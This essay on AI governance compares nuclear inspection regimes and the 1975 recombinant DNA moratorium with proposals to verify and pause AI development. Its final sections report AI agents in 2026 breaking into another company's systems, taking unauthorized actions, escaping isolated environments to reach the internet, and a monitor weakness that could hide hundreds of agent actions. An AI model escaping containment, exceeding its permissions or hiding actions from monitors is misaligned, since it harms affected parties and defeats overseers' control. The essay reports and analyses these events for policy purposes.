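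Finally, analysts combine these results with satellite images, trade records and tips from member governments, and the agency reports its conclusions each year. Aparo, in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, puts the staff who do this work at more than 900 people from 95 countries. They cannot punish anyone, but the agency's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto.

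The system works well where inspectors know to look. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these comprehensive agreements; countries that cheated did so elsewhere.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Most countries accept inspection because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and let the IAEA check that they comply. In return, they may use peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and most other members are dissatisfied with the five powers' progress.

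A country without a bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either, and the treaty's inspections let it check, a benefit the text doesn't mention. For many countries this made the choice an assurance game, in which each was willing to forgo the bomb if it was confident the others would too. Others could do without a bomb because American or Soviet nuclear weapons already protected them.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA checks only particular items and facilities in these countries, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa is the only country to have built its own weapons and given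 them up.

Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None got a bomb while still a member, but inspections were only part of the reason. Inspectors missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because the original inspection agreements covered little beyond what governments declared. Iraq came close to building a weapon before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

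That failure led to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes governments declare more and lets inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Under it, inspectors found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain at three Iranian sites. Iran is the only known case of a country pursuing a weapons programme under such a protocol, so the system's clean record is based on very few tests. The agency can also take years to clear an innocent country. In 2021, it was still looking into possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements.

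### Why mutual vulnerability made limits worth having

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals for a different reason. By the late 1960s, each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could hope to win a nuclear war. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, and fear of such retaliation is the basis of deterrence.

Suppose a country believes that 200 warheads are enough to deter its rival. If a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of its force, it needs 2,000 to have 200 left. If it puts many of them on submarines that the rival cannot find, so that an attack would destroy only half, it needs 400. Additional warheads would add expense but hardly any safety. Two countries in this position can both accept a cap, because each gives up weapons of little value and no longer has to fear that the other is building enough for a successful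 first strike.

Missile defences increase the number of warheads a country needs: if its rival can shoot down half of them, it needs twice as many. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their defences, accepting that they would stay vulnerable. They also froze the number of their long-range missile launchers that year. The Soviet Union refused inspections, which it saw as a cover for spying, but silos and submarines were big enough to count using satellites.

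A 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles introduced inspections, and later treaties extended them to long-range weapons. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to count and measure them. Baker reports that few people think either side ever tried to keep an arsenal far above a ratified limit. He finds one accusation of serious, secret cheating under the treaties with the most extensive inspections. In 2014 the United States said that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, which the United States later left.

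### The end of the last US-Russian limits

New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in over half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, long before the limits ended, and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Both governments still said they were keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). They probably meant it, since a few hundred extra warheads would have gained them little, but each side had become less able to check on the other.

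China's growing arsenal did more to end the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reports that it has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600, and Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000. The Trump administration won't accept a new deal without China, which refuses to freeze its arsenal while it is so far behind. Russia wants Britain and France included as well.

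In October Russia said it had received no answer to its offer to keep the old limits for another year, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova writes that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. She mentions no new cap.

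Nuclear inspection was never typical of arms control. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and verified compliance has declined for thirty years (Uppsala University, 2026). An AI treaty with strong inspections would therefore go against the trend.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because a frontier system needs many of them and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip production is a tighter chokepoint than uranium ever was, since many countries can mine uranium.

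Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units. A register would have none of the measurement error of a plutonium plant, and inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. But millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips.

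Such clusters would be hard to find because chips emit no radiation. A network of 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests and has detected all six of North Korea's. A training run produces no such signal, so investigators have to look for the building and its cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with a rough calculation of how quickly each cluster could do 10²⁵ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that number as a ceiling for a single training run. The table gives cluster size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the calculation assumes 400 trillion useful operations per chip per second.

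| Cluster size | Power | What an observer might see | Time to do 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, odd for such a small building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | One shipping container | 8 years |

Satellites find sites in the top two rows fairly reliably if nobody is hiding them, but Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study. Satellites might miss even those sites if someone deliberately hid them. A ceiling of 10²⁵ is therefore close to the lowest that outsiders could enforce. Another draft treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁴, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

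The ceiling also has to keep falling, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. One well-known estimate is that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months up to 2023. If that continued, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in about four and a half. The IAEA's critics have long argued that its quantities are eight times too high. At this pace, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall eightfold in two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower the ceiling regularly, which would keep the rule up to date but wouldn't help anyone find the smaller sites.

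Model weights make the comparison weaker still. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, so controlling plutonium limits the number of bombs. Chips can be reused after training a model, and the resulting weights are easy to copy. Running a model at scale takes many chips, but a criminal who wants help with a single attack needs only one copy. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to preventing the training of dangerous systems than to controlling them afterwards, when governments would have to rely on something like export controls on software.

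### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. He was considering rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips.

Secrecy is one of these difficulties. Companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models, and armies would worry more. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, and nearly all countries disclose their nuclear plants. Cost is another difficulty, though Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Laws and habits would also have to change, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, started with research reactors and only later covered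 all of a country's nuclear facilities.

The argument depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a modest inspection system that they can quickly strengthen. Baker also cautioned that governments may accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they fear AI less.

Later work has made the first preparation more concrete. One method resembles nuclear accounting. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training on trusted computers, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector also compares the declared work with the work the chips could have done. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 300,000 chip-days. If declared jobs account for 290,000,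 the inspector would want to know how the other 10,000 were used, because they are enough for about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the stricter ceiling.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check such rules. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, one to read the traffic between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. Any one of the six could in principle be enough by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Governments could start on these last three soon, though they work only if someone reveals a violation or lies unconvincingly about it. Much of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested, and a determined state could probably get around it.

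Some of the physical work is simpler. Under the START missile treaty, inspectors watched everything that left a missile plant. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could do the same for chips at data centres within two years. If the technology isn't good enough, a rule drafted by Scher and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to make sure they stay off. Almost anyone could check that, but the rule would be expensive for a company with a data centre full of customers' work.

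This research supports Baker's view of known data centres more than his overall conclusion. As with nuclear plants, undeclared sites are the weak point, and the problem grows each year as the need for compute falls. Inspectors also lack an agreed measure of danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks use physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, while no method of examining an AI system reliably shows what harm it might do. So an inspector might prove exactly how a company trained a model and still not know whether it was safe.

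### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect systems above some level of capability or compute, test them against safety standards and restrict their release. Smaller developers could carry on as before.

Critics of the comparison mainly object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists their reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI, because understanding why it would fail is informative.

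The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a contest between whole industries over chips, energy and talent. Governments could count chips, but they would have trouble agreeing on a cap, because no number of chips is enough in the way that 400 warheads might be.

The IAEA inspects countries without nuclear weapons most thoroughly and sees only selected sites in the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency that inspected the United States and China as lightly would miss most of the danger. It would need something closer to New START, under which the United States and Russia, the two strongest nuclear powers, opened their bases to each other's inspectors.

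The NPT's bargain would also be harder to repeat for AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear electricity, but if it gives up frontier AI, it may have to depend on American or Chinese systems for much of its economy. It would want a firm guarantee of access in return, and the nuclear powers' record on disarmament gives it little reason to trust such guarantees. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz describes, leading countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together deny chips to countries that stay out. They would have to share enough to compete with the attraction of a domestic AI industry.

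The IAEA's history suggests a more modest plan. The agency existed for 13 years before the NPT gave it most of its present work. An AI agency could similarly begin by keeping a register of chips and testing inspection methods, with no power to stop anyone. That would be the second of Baker's preparations, and countries could agree to it before they agreed on how dangerous AI is.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

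*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed about to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying and using hidden cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try to gain dominance this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

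Simple arithmetic shows that the incentive for sabotage is real. Suppose China counts its own ruin as a loss of 100 and the risk of American retaliation as a loss of 10. If it believes that an American project has a 30 per cent chance of ruining it, and that sabotage would halve this chance, then sabotage reduces its expected loss by 15 and is worth the risk of retaliation. If China put the initial chance at only 10 per cent, sabotage would reduce its expected loss by just 5, so China would leave the project alone.

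The United States therefore has a reason to lower China's fear even if China does nothing in return. In the terms of the test for restraint, some reassurance may be worthwhile for one country acting alone. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. But a promise not to make such threats is hard to believe if the United States has AI powerful enough to carry them out.

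MAIM is much less stable than the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but under MAIM a country must sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so it has to guess how close the project is. American intelligence misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. AI progress is at least as hard to judge from outside, and no obvious event marks when a project becomes intolerable. A country may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it acts early.

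Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer with copies of its weights in several places can resume after losing a data centre, and will probably move to sites that are harder to find. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret plants that inspectors missed. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without resolving the dispute over its nuclear programme. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do. Each would have to decide whether delaying a rival's training run by a few months was worth the risk of nuclear war, and the rival would know this and might doubt the threat.

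The danger of sabotage might still help bring about an agreement, because a government that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let inspectors show that nothing alarming is happening inside. RAND researchers whom Hatz cites argue that the NPT likewise became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. A shared belief that a runaway system would ruin its own builder could serve the same purpose as fear of a rival's missiles, but neither government has said it holds that belief.

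### Agreements made before the danger arrives

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's magazine, Arms Control Today, published *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026). The article argues that AI laboratories can now alter world security faster than governments can write rules, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Its summary calls on governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices constrain later ones.

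Governments have occasionally agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of a place before anyone had put them there, as they did with orbit in 1967 and the seabed in 1971. These bans were easy to accept because neither superpower badly wanted nuclear weapons in either place. By contrast, the companies and armies involved in AI want the technology very much.

*Controlling Tomorrow*, a paper first posted in 2019, gives another reason why early agreements are rare. States keep new technology secret to stop it from spreading, but secrecy also prevents them from judging how far ahead they are. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology usually already exists. AI companies publish a good deal about what they sell, so their rivals know more than Truman knew about Stalin's programme. They reveal much less about unreleased systems, the ones an early agreement would have to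 cover.

Some early steps avoid this problem because they help a country whatever its rivals do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether anyone could verify a pause in AI development and favors restraints of this kind, starting with human control over lethal decisions. Withholding a model's help with biological weapons is another, since terrorists could use that help against the country that built the model. Registering chips alone would not restrain anyone, but it is easiest to begin now, while a handful of factories make nearly all of them and the number already missing is perhaps a million.

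## Recombinant DNA: a pause run by the scientists themselves

Szilard's campaign for secrecy broke down in 1939 because one laboratory kept publishing. In 1974, biologists asked each other to give up certain experiments, and as far as anyone could tell, every laboratory did. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves this way since Szilard's appeal.

### A virus gene in a gut bacterium

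Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from a frog or a person, and put the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the new piece along with its own genes. A flask of these bacteria can then supply copies of the gene for study, or make a human protein such as insulin.

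In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. The next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned Berg that this was extremely dangerous, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a conference, which meant that almost any laboratory could do work that had needed rare skill. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

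The scientists feared that an altered gut bacterium might spread cancer genes from person to person, make a deadly toxin, or pass antibiotic resistance to disease-causing germs. Nobody had data on how likely any of this was.

### From the letter to the guidelines

The academy set up an eleven-member committee under Berg. On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and the other nine members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution in the larger field of putting animal genes into bacteria, and admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded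 most American research of this kind, to write safety rules, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The meeting was held at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives the number of participants as 155, including 21 journalists. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if an organism from their laboratory hurt someone. His talk frightened many of the scientists into wanting rules. The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything and hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one. An overwhelming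 majority voted to resume most of the work under safeguards. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against.

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference ended. Its guidelines came out in the summer of 1976 and were stricter than the conference had recommended.

### Matching precautions to experiments

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where people followed good practice. P2 added safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air, P3 added inward airflow throughout the laboratory, and at P4 scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

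Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, biologists used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, they had to weaken the strain until no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

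A millilitre of thick culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If a millilitre of an EK2 strain spilled, at most ten bacteria would survive, but a ten-litre spill could leave 100,000. This helps to explain why the guidelines normally limited experiments to less than ten litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product.

Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, set out the pairings in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The table gives some of them for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*.

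| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Fish or frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Monkeys or people | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

A biologist who wanted to study a chicken gene using unsorted chicken DNA, which might include an unknown virus, needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened EK2 strain. If she first purified the desired piece to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, she could use either a P2 laboratory with the EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with ordinary K-12. Learning more about the DNA therefore reduced the precautions required. Work on monkey DNA was much harder to arrange. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so this work could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories.

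NIH also ruled out some experiments, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous germs, used the genes for botulinum toxin, or deliberately released altered organisms into the environment.

### How the rules loosened

Singer's summary called for a review of the rules at least once a year. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment levels for most experiments and exempted some from the rules. It then made changes about every three months, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. By 1983, when Talbot wrote, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without demonstrating any hazard.

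The chicken experiment would normally need no special permission today. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* exempts most work with *E. coli* K-12 from the guidelines, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists cloning in K-12 among the exempt experiments.

NIH could loosen the rules safely because it had started with strict ones and because experiments that caused no harm provided the evidence. If K-12 had been dangerous in some rare way, a few years of experiments without harm might not have revealed the danger, but the experts could also draw on decades of experience with the strain.

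### Why stopping was cheap

The moratorium lasted seven months and covered a short list of experiments, partly because Berg's committee wanted others to accept it. Biologists could do other work in the meantime, and since their rivals had stopped too, they didn't risk losing a Nobel Prize to them by pausing. This was an assurance game, in which each player is willing to cooperate if they trust the others to do the same. Trust was likely here because the field was small, most people knew each other's plans, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the evidence to get credit.

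There was also hardly any money at stake. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reported that the technique had no practical application yet. Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first well-known company based on the technique, in 1976. The company sold shares to the public in 1980, after NIH had relaxed the rules.

NIH's power over funding, often credited in accounts of Asilomar, explains the guidelines better than it explains the moratorium, which nobody enforced. Funding mattered once the rules had to last for years. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth 50 to a laboratory and losing its grants would cost it 500. The laboratory should obey if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. If another sponsor would replace nine-tenths of the lost money, the penalty falls to 50, and even certain detection would barely deter it. Biologists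 had few such sponsors, and the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and other federal agencies also applied NIH's guidelines to their own grantees.

### Who was missing from the room

Most people at Asilomar made their living from the research they were judging. Several noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Pollack later said that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his own. Many also wanted to write the rules before Congress did. Critics complained that the organisers had left out experts in public health and the environment.

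The rules that followed were stricter than they needed to be, which suggests self-interest did not make the scientists careless. But this was an easy test, because they had to give up only a little for a short time. Nobody knows whether they would have voted to close the field if the evidence had looked worse.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, outsiders did get to judge the research. In 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work continue under NIH's guidelines with a few additions. They had no stake in the science and still reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, which is fairly good evidence that both groups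 judged well.

The guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Companies followed the guidelines anyway. They had more money than universities to spend on safety, and much to lose from an accident. Berg thinks the prospect of profitable products also ended political interest in a ban.

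The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, because they thought scientists had no control over the weapons and could not settle the ethical questions. One working group still warned of military uses and recommended a treaty against them. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had joined it, but was secretly building up a weapons programme, Biopreparat, which later employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists tried to make germs such as plague resistant to antibiotics, work much like the experiments that Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors defected in 1989. Claims that compliance with the moratorium was universal can therefore cover only the laboratories that outsiders could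 see.

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the programme included weapons and AI. One session dealt with organisms that people intend to release, such as engineered crops or microbes that clean up pollution. An organiser's account, *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, explains that the 1975 meeting led people to equate physical containment with safety, which doesn't help with organisms meant to live outdoors. AI has a similar gap, because a company can isolate a model during training and testing but then sells it to millions of people.

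### Grace's study of Asilomar as a precedent for AI

Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's campaign, examined the conference for MIRI in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). She began with six features that make work on AI safety look unpromising: the danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, the forecast is complicated, the remedies are of little use if the danger isn't real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and the work starts 15 years or more before the expected danger.

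She found that Asilomar broadly shared four of these features. It differed in that many leading biologists were worried, and they were dealing with experiments they had already planned. The case therefore could not show that scientists will act on a distant danger. A closer example came in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, even though they thought such organisms were at least ten years away.

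Both differences Grace lists between Asilomar and AI have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, now warn of disaster, and AI companies are dealing with systems that have got out of their test environments. But her list leaves out money and rivalry, which she discusses elsewhere in the study. She quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today.

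She is cautious about calling Asilomar a success. The scientists did what they set out to do, and laboratories became safer in general, but the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the conference probably didn't prevent any disaster. It is also unclear how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria, for example, proved hardier than their makers believed.

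Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it delays the disaster by only about a month. To keep the chance of such a disaster over ten years to no more than 1 per cent, the procedures would have to cut the escape rate about 12,000-fold. Levels of precaution like P1 to P4 suit dangers that people can survive and learn from, which probably describes most misuse of AI. They suit loss of control over AI only if the top level is extremely reliable.

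### Principles and open letters

AI researchers chose Asilomar for their own meeting in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, organised it as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre. CSER's co-founders, including Rees, took part. The meeting produced 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

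Thousands of people endorsed the AI principles, which were also drawn up at Asilomar, but they had little else in common with the work of 1975. The biologists' plan specified the containment needed for each type of experiment, and NIH made it a condition of funding. The AI principles did not say which systems were too dangerous to build or what a developer had to do before building one, and nobody's funding depended on them.

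In March 2023 the same institute published a more specific open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company a few months later.

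The biologists had stopped for about as long as the 2023 letter proposed, so the length of the pause was not the problem. Most signers of the Berg letter did the kind of research it described, and they promised to hold back themselves. Few of the 2023 signers could have trained a successor to GPT-4, so they were mostly asking others to stop. The biologists also named two types of experiment to pause and a meeting to decide what came next. A six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have cost the companies far more, and there was no agreed way to end it.

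In 2023 Anthropic published a policy with rising levels of precaution, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it withdrew that pledge and said it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise now depends on what other companies do, and it is weakest in a close race, when each company has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

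Since then, people have talked more about pacing than about pausing. "Pacing" appears in the titles of a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and of Dario Amodei's essay that September. Slowing down is easier to agree to than stopping, but harder to check. Anyone who can see a company's data centre can tell whether it has stopped training, but to show that it is training more slowly than it would have, they would need to know its original plans.

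### How the pauses of 2026 ended

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading companies paused some of their work, though no pledge or treaty required it. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August after its agents broke into another company's systems. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

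OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its isolated environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to get out unnoticed. The test resembled NIH's requirement to show that weakened bacteria would die outside the laboratory. But unlike K-12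 bacteria, an AI agent can look for weak points in its containment, so a barrier that holds against one model may fail against the next.

Outsiders also had less say than in 1976. NIH's advisory committee examined the data on each weakened strain before biologists could use the strain at the EK2 level. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. When they published their findings on 22 October, they had not verified the fixes, and training had resumed three weeks earlier.

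Anthropic's latest delay was still in effect in early December. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training on its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build a successor. Amodei called the steps precautionary and said the delay could last longer if work on safeguards went too slowly.

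These pauses are better evidence that AI companies can stop than any open letter. They don't show that a company will hold back for long when only others would benefit. Stopping for a few weeks was probably in each company's own interest, even if no one else stopped. An escaped agent exposes its maker to lawsuits and angry customers, and Anthropic wanted part of its delay to protect its model weights from thieves. The biologists' pause was also short, but it covered every known laboratory at once and ended in common rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop, what to fix and when it was safe to go on, while their competitors could keep training.

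### What could do the work of NIH's money

No public body funds most frontier AI, so none can threaten to withdraw funding. Private investors fund most of it, and they usually oppose pauses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The filing also revealed details of security failures that the company had not previously made public. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about serious risks, and false statements can be costly. Investors are therefore a poor replacement for NIH in enforcing safety rules, but the duty to inform them may bring useful information to light.

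A large customer, such as a government, could do more by refusing to buy AI services from developers that don't meet a common safety standard, much as other federal agencies applied NIH's rules to their own grantees. This would work best while government contracts are a large share of a developer's income, because a company with hundreds of millions of other customers can survive losing even a big one. The suppliers of chips and data centres have more leverage, because a developer can't train models without them, but several also own shares in AI companies and profit when training speeds up.

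Dworkin's talk suggests that legal liability can frighten people who have no reason to fear losing grants. Liability works for harm that a company could pay for, but a company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so it will take too little care to prevent the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers will cover.

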